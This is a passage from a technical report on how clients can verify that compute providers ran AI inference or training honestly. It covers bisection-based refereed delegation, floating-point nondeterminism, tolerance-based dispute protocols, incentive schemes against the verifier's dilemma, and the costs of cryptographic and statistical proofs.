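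- If the trainers name different operations or connections, she looks up the model that the client specified.
- If they give different inputs, she traces the input to its source. For a parameter from the starting state, she asks for a Merkle proof, which only the honest trainer can supply. For the output of an earlier operation, she reads the correct hash from that operation's record, which the trainers don't dispute.
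- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, she runs the operation, or has the trainers split it into smaller ones first.

Only the last of these cases requires her to repeat any of the model's computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. In the run of 160,000 steps, a hundredth of one step is about a sixteen-millionth of the training. Even the largest operation in most language models, a matrix multiplication in the attention layer, splits into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. All this assumes that honest trainers get bit-for-bit identical results, which Verde's reproducible operators have to ensure.

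### What one honest party can guarantee

Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider because that provider wins this kind of dispute against every rival. If all the providers collude on the same false result, the referee accepts it.

Conway and colleagues compare this guarantee with a majority vote. If each of ten validators (parties who check results) is dishonest with probability one half, at least one is honest with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. A majority vote would be safe only about 62% of the time, even counting ties as safe. But both figures assume that the validators turn dishonest independently. If one firm runs all ten under different names, the 99.9% drops to 50%. Arun and colleagues raise a related worry about trainers that use the same outside data centre and so suffer the same faults.

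The honest party also needs the data. Some rollups post only a hash of their transactions to the blockchain and leave a committee to store the transactions. Capretto and colleagues point out that the committee can help a false result get accepted by withholding the transactions, because nobody else can then recompute the result. The honest party must also be able to reach the referee and answer every round in time, since missing a deadline means losing the dispute.

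### Many parties and deliberate delay

A client that hires three providers has at most two disputes to settle. But anybody can take part in an open network, and one attacker can pose as hundreds of participants, which is called a Sybil attack. None of the attacker's false claims will win, but the honest party has to refute them all before the correct result can become final.

Canetti and colleagues gave two ways to handle more than two parties. The honest party can argue with all its opponents at once, which soon exceeds its computing power, or the referee can eliminate them one at a time, which takes time proportional to their number. Conway and colleagues find the same worst case for opML, where each malicious verifier can delay the result by one full dispute. If a dispute can last a day, 300 malicious verifiers could delay a correct result by about ten months.

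An attacker loses a bond each time they delay the result, but the delay can be worth more to them than the bond. Nehab and Teixeira argue that a fixed bond may be too small when a lot of money depends on the result. A bond that rises with the amount at stake would deter the attacker, but would also shut out honest challengers who can't afford it.

A knockout tournament would limit the winner among 301 parties to nine matches. But parties that support the same final result have nothing to dispute, so the referee has to merge them into a team. Team members may still disagree about intermediate states, so a dishonest party can join the team that backs the correct result, give false hashes during the bisection and lose on purpose. Dishonest parties can use the same trick in rollups, and Capretto and colleagues note that winning one game there doesn't prove the winner right. There, a result becomes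 final only if it still has bonds behind it after all challenges have ended.

Nehab and Teixeira fix the tournament by making every party commit to the whole run at the start. The commitment is the top hash of a Merkle tree whose leaves are the hashes of all the states, in order. Parties with the same top hash form a team, and its members can no longer disagree about any state. In a match, the referee moves down both teams' trees together. At each level she asks each team for the two hashes below the current one and checks that they combine to give it. If the left-hand hashes differ between the teams, she goes left, and otherwise right. A false answer fails the check. Any member can answer for its team, so if a saboteur stays silent, an honest member can answer instead.

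Verde covers disputes among more than two trainers only briefly. Arun and colleagues suggest repeating the two-party protocol or holding a tournament, and they merge trainers that return the same output. On an open network, this merging would seem to allow the same sabotage unless the trainers also committed to their intermediate states in advance.

Recording a hash after every instruction would slow the run too much, so the parties start with a sparse record and add detail only where teams disagree. The added detail can split a team and start a smaller tournament inside the match. Nehab and Teixeira tried the scheme on a program that computes electricity bills for 100 households in about 10.2 billion instructions. Recording a hash every 2²⁴ instructions lengthened the run from 109 to 250 seconds on one processor core.

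In the test, one honest party faced 300 cheats, some of whom altered a household's data just after the program had checked its signature. The honest party won in 128 minutes. Nehab and Teixeira estimate that this would fall to 72 minutes, or nine rounds of eight minutes, if each party had its own core. At eight minutes each, 300 disputes in a row would take 40 hours. All 301 parties shared one computer, so the test did not include the delays of a real blockchain.

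### Verde in use

There is less evidence of practical use for neural networks than for rollups, and most of it comes from Gensyn, the company that developed Verde. Gensyn says in *Verde Verification System In Production* that it has deployed Verde in Judge, a system in which an AI model evaluates answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a first application, a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence is released step by step. Neither post gives the number of disputes or describes one. Arun and colleagues had left a version with a blockchain as referee to future work, partly because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in arithmetic for the fractional numbers that neural networks use.

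In December 2025 Gensyn opened Delphi, a market for bets on how well AI models would do in tests, on a trial network with test tokens. MPost's *Gensyn’s Delphi Debuts As Real-Time Trading Platform For Open-Source AI Benchmarks* (2025) reported that Verde verified the evaluations. Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 ‘델파이’ 운영 개시* reported that Gensyn launched its main network on 22 April 2026 and began running Delphi there as a broader market. An AI model that the market's creator names in advance now decides who wins.

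Gensyn's more recent material emphasizes re-running whole jobs. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* describes an environment that produces identical results on any supported hardware, with a receipt that lets anyone repeat the run. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* presents this as the verifiable option, alongside faster models for markets that need less checking. Anyone who doubts a result has to use the receipt to repeat the entire run, whereas Verde's referee repeats at most one operation. Repeating the run is probably good enough for a single answer from a model, because it takes little compute. Bisection becomes worthwhile when the job is as long as a training run or the referee is as limited as a blockchain.

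Gensyn also proposes a check for training that takes less computation, in which a second provider re-runs only one randomly chosen stretch between saved states. If the trainer falsified one stretch in twenty, this provider would pick a falsified stretch only 5% of the time. One honest checker therefore no longer guarantees a correct result, and the scheme depends on a penalty large enough to deter cheating.

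Gensyn says that Verde checks execution and doesn't detect a model's hallucinations. The input data can also be wrong. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, a creator who settles a market with a verifiable model manually retrieves the data, such as a rainfall figure from a weather site.

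## What if honest machines give different answers?

Bisection is fair only if honest parties always get the same result. Suppose two honest providers run the same model on the same input and their results differ in the seventh digit. Their hashes will be completely different, so the referee will find a step where the runs differ and take a bond from a provider that did nothing wrong. This often happens with neural networks because of the way computers add.

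### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 gives 1250 because the exact sum, 1253.4, has too many digits.

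Now suppose two machines add 1230, 4 and 4 in the same format. One adds from left to right and gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. The other adds the two fours first and gets 8, then 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Both machines followed the rules. Among real formats, the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven decimal digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two to three.

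A network adds up thousands of products to get a single value. A graphics processor (GPU) often splits such a sum into parts, sums the parts in parallel and then combines them. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual routines in language models combine the parts in a fixed order, so the common explanation that results vary because the parts finish in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong for these models. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits every time.

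On a server, results differ mainly because of other customers' requests. The server processes requests in batches, and the GPU's routines split their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) adds that results can change with the type of GPU and the number of GPUs that share a model.

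### How a rounding error changes a whole text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible token, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. The model then uses the extended text to compute the probabilities for the next token. A rounding error can change which token the program picks when two are almost equally likely.

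Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe a case where the program always picked the most probable token. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The two runs therefore wrote different words at that point and continued from different texts.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, both standard deviations fell to zero on that test and stayed small on the others. More digits make a changed token rarer but cannot rule it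 out. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes prompts that still give different text when run alone and in a batch, even when the program always picks the most probable token.

Programs often choose a token by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities instead of picking the most probable. The random numbers come from a generator, and a starting number called the seed determines its whole sequence. If the seed and the probabilities are the same, a re-run repeats every draw.

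A fixed seed can still lead to different tokens if the probabilities have shifted. Suppose the random number generator gives 0.48, and the program picks "know" if the number is below that token's probability and "have" if it falls in the next range. In the first run, "know" has a probability of 0.4975, so the program picks "know". In the second, its probability is 0.4664, so the program picks "have". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that OpenAI's service still produced differences in a test with fixed seeds over thousands of completions, though they were sparse and concentrated at a small number of token positions.

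It also matters who chooses the seed. A provider that chooses its own could generate fifty answers with different seeds and submit the one it likes best, and a re-run with that answer's seed would confirm it.

An honest re-run of the agent for the battery report could therefore start to differ from the original on the first page and end with a different recommendation, so a mismatch would not show that the operator had cheated. Engineers have tried to solve this problem either by making every machine produce the same bits or by accepting results that are close enough.

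### Making every machine agree

Verde relies on a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of addition. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU work on many entries at once, but adds the terms of each sum one after another in a set order. Any GPU that follows the same arithmetic standard then gets the same bits, so providers with different hardware can check each other's results.

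The fixed order leaves part of the GPU idle. Arun and colleagues say in their introduction that it adds less than 30% to the time for multiplying large matrices, but their benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. For a Llama model with one billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre GPU, RepOps added 58% to inference time and 67% to training time. It almost doubled inference time for the version with eight billion parameters. RepOps works only in FP32 and on a single GPU, while providers often run large models in 16-bit formats across several GPUs.

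Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a method by Srivastava and colleagues, which computes at higher precision and then rounds. If a value is so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded the value, and anyone who repeats the run rounds it the same way. Training GPT-2, an older language model, took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with this method and produced 18 megabytes of records per training step. The method works only if differences between machines stay within the extra digits.

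EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, avoids much of the overhead by requiring everyone to use the same type of GPU. The system, described in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), also fixes the driver, software and seed for each request, and replaces routines whose order of addition can vary. In the company's own tests, two machines with H100 GPUs produced identical results in all 10,000 runs. In a separate test, the results still matched when the team varied the batch size by 20%. The system added about 1.8% to the response time. Faulty memory caused some mismatches during testing until the team turned on error correction.

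When the team compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the results matched. EigenAI's probabilities can be compared only when they come from matching hardware, so a challenger has to find the right GPU before it can check anything. The 1.8% therefore can't be compared directly with RepOps's 58%, since the two systems don't achieve the same thing. The two teams also tested different models and number formats.

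EigenAI settles disputes by vote. The operator publishes an encrypted copy of the request and the answer, with a signed receipt. If someone challenges the answer, a committee repeats the whole run inside secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that hide data from the machine's owner. Each member compares the bytes of the new answer with those of the original, and the original stands if two-thirds agree that they match. One honest re-run is enough to detect fraud, as Alves and colleagues say, but whoever detects it still has to win the vote, so the design lacks refereed delegation's guarantee that one honest party prevails.

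### Accepting answers that are close enough

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) presents a system that lets providers use their usual routines and different GPUs. The system compares results one operator (a single operation in the network) at a time and uses two kinds of tolerance.

One way to set the tolerance is to calculate a bound on the rounding error. In FP32, each addition can introduce a relative error of at most *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. For a sum that takes *k* additions, the total error is at most *ku*/(1 − *ku*) times the sum of the terms' absolute values. With 4,096 additions, this factor is about 0.00024. But rounding errors tend to cancel, so if they are independent and average zero, a factor of roughly 4*u*√*k* holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For the same sum, that factor is about 0.000015, or one-sixteenth of the worst case. TAO uses the probabilistic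 bound because the worst-case bound would let a cheat pass off too large an error as rounding.

The other tolerance comes from measurement. Before the model goes into service, its owner runs sample inputs on several types of GPU and records how far the results differ at each operator. The differences are summarized by percentile, so half of the values might differ by less than one amount and 90% by less than another. TAO takes the largest difference seen at each percentile and multiplies it by three for safety. For the two language models tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, which classifies images, the measured errors and theoretical bounds were about the same size.

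A dispute in TAO resembles bisection, but it can't compare hashes, because honest results differ:

1. The challenger runs the model and objects if its result differs from the proposer's by more than the measured thresholds allow.
2. The proposer cuts the network into consecutive slices and commits to the data going in and out of each.
3. The challenger picks the first slice whose output exceeds the thresholds, which means accepting everything before it. The two sides repeat this until one operator remains.
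4. If the proposer's output for that operator falls outside the theoretical bound, the proposer loses. If it falls inside, a committee runs the operator and votes on whether the output meets the measured thresholds.

Yao and colleagues tested the system on BERT-large, Qwen3-8B, ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion, using four types of Nvidia GPU. They needed 11 to 13 rounds to find the disputed operator, cutting the network in half each time. The settings that keep the software as repeatable as possible added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time, but that figure covers only the proposer's normal run in FP32. A challenger still has to run the model to check whether there is anything to dispute.

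They also tested three of the models against a cheating proposer, who added tiny errors throughout the network to change its prediction without exceeding the tolerances. No attack succeeded against the measured thresholds, even when they loosened these by another factor of three. Up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the probabilistic bound alone, which is why TAO needs the committee. The system raised no false disputes over 1,000 honest inputs, but the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which could mean many false disputes for a busy service.

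These attacks on Qwen3-8B each targeted a single next token, usually one that was not close to being chosen. In a long text, a cheat could wait for a near-tie like the one between "know" and "have", where even an honest rounding error changes the choice. Yao and colleagues propose a tie-break rule fixed in advance, such as taking the first token in alphabetical order when two are nearly tied. In most such cases, this prevents the cheat from picking the token. But two honest machines could still disagree about whether a gap right at the limit counts as a near-tie.

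### Checking a finished text in one pass

A model has to write its tokens in sequence, but a checker already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make re-checking faster. A verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model together, then compares the model's internal values with those the provider committed to, allowing differences within a tolerance set by tests on real hardware.

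The verifier re-runs the model on the provider's own tokens, so an early rounding error can't lead to a different text. A match shows that the large model processed this text, but a dishonest provider could have a small model write the text and then run the large one on it. So a complete check must also confirm that the large model would have picked those tokens, given the seed and the sampling rule.

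Wang and colleagues estimate that verification costs about 1% as much as inference. Most of the saving comes from using the GPU more efficiently, because the parallel pass used for verification performs roughly as many calculations as generating the text. Their formula sets the relative cost equal to the prompt's share of all tokens, so the 1% applies to a short prompt with a very long answer. By the same formula, checking a one-page summary of a long document would cost nearly as much as generating it.

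VeriLLM draws a small group of verifiers at random for each job and assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. But if 40% of a large network is dishonest, about 32% of groups of five will still have a dishonest majority. A provider that loses can appeal once to a new group, and Wang and colleagues argue that this option makes honest voting the best strategy for every verifier. Their argument depends on verifiers caring about rewards and penalties. If the dishonest 40% voted against an honest provider regardless of the penalties, the provider would lose both votes about one time in ten.

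The designs differ in what they accept as a match and in whom the parties have to trust:

| Design | What counts as a match | Who settles a dispute | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verde with RepOps | Identical bits on different GPUs | A referee who runs at most one operator | One honest provider; FP32 on a single GPU |
| EigenAI | Identical bits on one type of GPU | A committee that repeats the whole run | Honest members hold two-thirds of the deposits; the enclaves are secure |
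| TAO | Each operator within its tolerance | A bound check or a committee that runs one operator | Well-calibrated thresholds; an honest majority if the committee votes |
| VeriLLM | Internal values within a tolerance | Randomly drawn verifiers, with one appeal | Well-calibrated thresholds; an honest majority of all verifiers |

Someone has to recalibrate the thresholds before providers start using a new GPU or software version, because the change can push honest results past the old ones. The committees in these designs repeat a calculation, so an outsider with the same hardware and data can check their verdict. A panel's verdict on whether a text is true or good is much harder to check.

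### When the weights are secret

All four designs require the checkers to have the model's weights, the learned parameters that determine its output. If the model is public, a customer who suspects a provider has substituted a cheaper version can run the original elsewhere and compare the outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same public model has performed differently at different providers, which may be due to differences in compression, prompt templates or software.

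A customer of a closed model can check an answer only by sending the same prompt again. If the answers change sharply from one week to the next despite a fixed seed, the provider may have changed the model or its settings, but the customer can't tell which. Stable answers don't show that the provider is running the model it advertised, because the provider produces both the original answer and the one it is compared with.

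To do better, the customer needs the provider's cooperation. Yao and colleagues suggest that a provider could commit to its weights and give approved auditors access to them, under a contract or a regulator's supervision. The auditors could settle disputes while the model stays private, but the customer would have to trust them. An enclave could instead sign a statement of which program it ran, but the customer would then have to trust the company that made the processor.

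A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that reveals none of the computation's secret inputs, so customers could use one to check the provider without seeing the weights. Yao and colleagues report that producing one for a single run of a large language model can take tens of minutes, and that some systems need up to a terabyte of memory. The proof would also have to refer to a published commitment, and the customer would still need a reason to believe the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

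Even if the model's weights are secret, someone can still challenge the battery report itself, because its regression and citations can be checked against references that don't depend on which model wrote the report.

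## How does the cost of checking grow, and who pays it?

The designs described so far keep the referee's work small and the provider's overhead moderate, but challengers also have to find out whether there is anything to dispute. In a scheme with an open challenge window, this work is usually the largest expense, and often nobody has agreed to pay for it.

### Four costs

Such a scheme costs money when the proposer commits to every output, when challengers watch for false ones, when the two sides argue out any dispute, and while everyone waits for the challenge window to close.

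The amount of computation that commitments require depends on how often the proposer hashes its work. In *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019), each provider commits to the complete record of a run, so it must update its Merkle tree after every step. With the four-gigabyte memory in opML, that would mean 27 hashes for each changed cell. Verde's trainers hash only at a few saved points, which takes very little time compared with the training.

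Watching takes more computing because a false hash looks like a true one, so a challenger normally has to repeat the work. If five challengers watch a service closely, together they run every job five more times, even if the provider never cheats. A faster check such as VeriLLM's single pass needs less GPU time, but the challenger still has to run the whole text through the model.

Checking by dispute takes no work until someone objects, and bisection then keeps the referee's work small even when the job is long. If a job becomes a million times longer, a dispute takes only twenty more rounds, while watching the whole job takes a million times as much work.

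The delay is mostly a fixed number of days. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, give seven days as typical. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, explain that honest parties need time to get their messages through because a blockchain can be congested and attackers can block a challenger's messages. The window must also be long enough for a challenger to repeat the job. If a training run took 30 days, a challenger who started at the end with the same hardware would still be computing when a seven-day window closed. The proposer can shorten the computing time by publishing 20 saved states instead of only their hashes. Challengers with 20 times the hardware could then check the stretches between saved states in parallel, in a day and a half, though the total work would stay the same. Refereed delegation avoids this delay.

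| Cost | Growth with the length of the job | When it arises | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | In proportion, and faster with more frequent hashing | Every output | The proposer |
| Watching | In proportion, times the number of challengers | Every output that someone checks | The challengers |
| Dispute | Logarithmic for the referee; about one more run for each side | Only after an objection | Both sides at first, then the loser |
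| Delay | A fixed period, but at least the time for a re-run | Every output | The client who waits and the proposer whose bond is tied up |

In this example, a job costs $10 to run, and the other figures are made up but plausible. Hashing adds 1%, or 10 cents. Two challengers repeat every job, which adds $20. A dispute costs $30, but only one job in a thousand leads to one, so disputes add 3 cents per job on average. Tying up a $1,000 bond for a week at 5% annual interest costs 96 cents. Checking therefore adds about $21 per job, and the challengers' repeat runs account for 95% of that.

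Published comparisons tend to leave out the cost of challengers repeating the work to check it. In a simulation, Chan and colleagues put the cost of a query at about 6 cents with an open challenge window and about $45 with a cryptographic proof. They count the cost of publishing data, verifying the proof and resolving disputes, but not the cost of the challengers' work. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues also rate the challenge method as having low overhead, because they count only the burden on the machines that do the original job.

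### How much checking deters a cheat

Challengers don't have to check everything if the bond is large enough. If they check a random share *p* of outputs and a check always exposes a false one, a cheat loses its bond with probability *p*. If a successful cheat gains *g* and the bond is *S*, cheating stops being profitable once *p* exceeds *g*/(*g* + *S*). With a gain of $1 and a bond of $99, that threshold is 1%. For the $10 job, checking at that rate would cut the cost of watching from $20 to 10 cents.

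The share of outputs that challengers must check rises quickly with the stakes. If someone uses the output to settle a $10,000 bet, a cheat with a $99 bond stops profiting only when challengers check 99% of outputs. Bringing the share back to 1% would require a $990,000 bond.

The bond must also cover each output separately. Suppose a provider posts one $99 bond for 100 outputs and falsifies them all, while challengers check 1% at random. The provider keeps about $99 from the unchecked outputs. It has a 63% chance of losing the bond, which is an average loss of about $63, so it comes out about $36 ahead on average. The rule also fails if the provider can guess which outputs challengers will check, because it can then falsify only the others.

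### The verifier's dilemma

The rule for deterring cheats depends on somebody checking. Suppose a check costs *c* and a challenger who catches a fraud receives a reward *R*. If a fraction *f* of outputs is false, checking one earns *fR* on average, so it loses money when *f* is below *c*/*R*. If a check costs 10 cents and the reward is $50, challengers motivated only by money won't check when fewer than 0.2% of outputs are false. The better the deterrent works, the less reason anyone has to check, a problem that designers of these systems call the *verifier's dilemma*.

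When nobody checks, cheating is always profitable, so fraud rises until checking becomes worthwhile again. In the simplest model, providers cheat on 0.2% of outputs and challengers check 1%, and neither side can gain by changing its rate alone. Out of a million outputs, 2,000 are false and challengers catch 20. They spend $1,000 on 10,000 checks and collect $1,000 in rewards. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) cites earlier work that found this kind of equilibrium, with a steady rate of cheating, in most existing decentralised systems. Providers who care about their reputation may cheat less than the model predicts.

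In this model, a larger reward for challengers reduces fraud, but a larger bond alone doesn't, because challengers respond by checking less. The reward can come out of the bond, but if the successful challenger received the whole bond, a cheat who feared exposure could challenge its own output from a second account and get its money back. Competition among challengers also weakens the incentive to check. If five challengers find the same fraud and split the $50 reward, each receives $10, and checking pays only when at least 1% of outputs are false.

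The problem gets worse with longer jobs, because *c* is higher. It is also severe when a person has to do the check. Suppose someone needs three hours, at $50 an hour, to look up the forty citations in the battery report. With a reward of $500, the search pays only if at least 30% of such reports contain a false citation.

### Paying for checks

The fee for checking has to depend on something that only a person who did the work would know. A challenger can collect a flat fee without checking, by reporting that everything looks fine.

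Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation through the Ethereum blockchain, plants errors to keep challengers checking. It occasionally has a provider submit a wrong answer on purpose, without penalty, and pays a prize to challengers who find it. If 0.5% of outputs contain a planted error worth $50, a check that costs 10 cents earns 25 cents on average, even if no provider ever cheats. Users fund the prizes through their fees, so in effect they pay challengers for each check with a chance at a prize.

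The operator can also use planted errors to estimate *d*, the detection rate needed to interpret an output's survival. Since the operator knows how many errors were planted, the estimate is the share of them that challengers find. It is sound only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. This is easy to arrange when the check is a re-run, because a re-run exposes any difference between its result and the output being checked.

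Kong and colleagues are sceptical of Truebit and argue that in equilibrium there is a small probability that its participants skip the work and report at random. Their short account of the system covers bonds, challenges and deadlines but not planted errors, so their criticism may apply only to a version without planted errors.

Zhang and Wang's *Proof of Sampling* makes checking a paid job that the system assigns at random:

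1. The system picks a server at random to answer a request.
2. With probability *p*, it picks another server, which answers the same request without seeing the earlier answer.
3. If the two answers match, both servers receive the ordinary fee.
4. If they differ, all servers in the network vote on who was wrong, and a two-thirds majority decides. A server that loses the vote pays a penalty.

The checker receives its fee whether or not it finds fraud, so it has no reason to stop when fraud becomes rare. It can't guess the answer either, because it would pay the penalty for a mismatch. Zhang and Wang prove that the only equilibrium is for everyone to be honest when *p* > *C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)), where *p* is the share of requests checked, *C* is the cost of running the model, *r* is the share of servers that collude, *R* is the fee, and *S* is the penalty. If a run costs 10 cents, the fee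 and penalty add up to $100, and 10% of servers collude, the system has to check just over 0.11% of requests. If 90% collude, it has to check just over 1%. Users don't need to wait for a challenge window, because a rational server has no reason to cheat.

The formula assumes that a cheat can gain at most the fee, so it doesn't cover the $10,000 bet. The proof also assumes that two servers' answers match only if both are honest or they collude, which seems doubtful for AI models. In Zhang and Wang's example of cheating, a server runs the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 instead of the 70-billion-parameter version. Their network fixes the random seed and the arithmetic so that honest servers agree. Two servers that independently switched to the same smaller model would also agree, and both would collect the fee.

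Kong and colleagues' *minimal refereed mechanism* gives every job to two providers and sets the payments so that each can gain at the other's expense. If their answers and commitments match, each gets a modest payment. If they differ, a referee settles the dispute with a method like bisection. The winner then gets a much larger payment, and the loser gets nothing.

Suppose the job costs $1 to run, the modest payment is $1.50 and the large one is $15. Two honest providers each make 50 cents. If they agree to skip the work and submit the same invented answer, each makes $1.50. But either could instead run the job and submit the true answer, receiving $15 for $1 of computing. Each knows that the other faces the same temptation, so the agreement fails. An honest pair has no reason to start cheating, because a provider who submits a false answer against a true one earns nothing. In equilibrium,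 the client only has to check that the two answers are equal.

The client pays for at least two runs, plus the heavy hashing. Kong and colleagues say that a client with many jobs can nearly halve the overhead by giving most of them to a single provider. The scheme still works if the providers talk to each other, but not if they make a binding agreement to share the winnings. Two providers on a blockchain could write such an agreement into a smart contract, and a firm that secretly owned both could collude without one.

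### Proofs that need no challenger

Anybody can check a cryptographic proof without repeating the run, so there is no need for watchers or a challenge window, and it doesn't matter how many parties are dishonest.

In early 2025, such proofs were impractical for language models of a useful size. Arun and colleagues estimated at the time that a proof took as much computation as running the model 10,000 times or more. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to check.

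By November 2026, two systems had brought the ratio below 100. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that a model with 32 billion parameters produced a given text. It replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every rounding has one correct result. On one GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Across several job sizes, the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as running the original in a fast 8-bit format.

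FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic, handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of about 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.

These ratios depend heavily on what the proof is compared with. Solberg's test job has a long prompt and only 16 generated tokens. FlashProve's overhead is also relative to prompt processing, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Generating a token takes much longer than processing one in the prompt. By Solberg's timings, a job of the same total length with 512 generated tokens would take about 20 seconds for a single user, so the proof would take less than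 five times as long. On a server that handles 32 requests at once, each request takes far less server time, which raises the ratio back to around 40.

Both systems also have drawbacks that the ratios don't include. Sable's whole-number model agrees with the original on the most probable token at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. Its proofs are at least about 135 megabytes for this model and leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so the system suits only open ones. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply. Solberg points out that it doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position, so a provider would have to serve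 the whole-number model or accept a looser check.

Training still takes much longer to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

If a proof takes 50 times as much computing as running the job, it uses as much as 50 challengers who each repeat the job. A network in which hundreds of parties recompute everything would therefore save work by switching to proofs. But a client who can rely on a random check of 1% of the work uses only a hundredth of a run per job, one five-thousandth of what the proof uses.

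### Trusted hardware and statistical proofs

Trusted hardware, meaning a secure enclave that signs a statement of what it ran, adds much less overhead. Chan and colleagues put the slowdown at 15–20%, based on Nvidia's figures rather than their own measurements. The client gets the answer and the signature within about half a second, but has to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have broken such enclaves, for example with the Foreshadow attack on Intel processors.

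A statistical proof makes cheating risky without ruling it out. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to all the values inside the network during a run, then reveals only a few of them, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. The method assumes that models which behave differently also have clearly different internal values, as the paper found for an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. Producing the proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof.

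A provider that cheats may escape any one check but is unlikely to escape many. If each check had a 10% chance of exposing a false run, a provider that cheated on 50 requests would have only a 0.5% chance of escaping every time. A 10% chance is also ten times what is needed for the $99 bond to deter a $1 fraud. The evidence for the detection rate is the weak point, because Anchuri and colleagues tested only several ways to forge the internal values. They detected all of them, but someone may find a better one. They also offer a refereed version for disputes between two servers, which finds the correct output in a logarithmic number of rounds.

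*TOPLOC* instead uses a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token reply. Checking the fingerprint takes much less time than the original run and produced no errors in the team's tests, but the checker has to run the model.

| Method | Computing beyond the original run | Wait | What the client relies on | Source and date |
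|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open challenge window | Hashing, plus one run per challenger | Typically 7 days | One honest challenger who actually checks | Chan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Refereed delegation | At least one more run | Until both answers arrive | One honest provider | Arun and colleagues, 2025 |
| Replication with a majority vote | One run per extra provider | Until the answers arrive | An honest majority | Akbari Nodehi and colleagues, 2026 |
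| Random sampling | A share *p* of a run | Almost none | Rational servers and limited collusion | Zhang and Wang, 2024 |
| Trusted hardware | 15–20% | Under a second | The chip's maker | Chan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Statistical proof | Milliseconds | Almost none | A detection rate measured against known attacks | Anchuri and colleagues, 2026 |
| Cryptographic proof, early 2025 | At least 10,000 runs | Minutes to weeks | Cryptography | Arun and colleagues, 2025 |
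| Cryptographic proof, late 2026 | 41–50 runs, or about 90 against 8-bit software | Minutes | Cryptography | Solberg, 2026 |
| Cryptographic proof of fine-tuning | About 1,000 times each step | Minutes per step | Cryptography | Xia and colleagues, 2026 |

Designers can also combine these methods. Chan and colleagues propose to run models on trusted hardware, demand a cryptographic proof for up to 1% of answers at random, and leave the rest open to challenge. They report an average delay of 0.8 seconds with 1% spot checks, but they also say that a proof for a seven-billion-parameter model takes more than 1,200 seconds. By their own formula, proving 1% of answers would then add more than 12 seconds to the average. When a proof took as much computation as 10,000 runs of the model, such spot checks would have added the equivalent of 100 runs to the average job. At Sable's ratio they add about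 half a run, which is less than a single challenger adds by repeating every job.

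## Why does open-ended text resist this kind of check?

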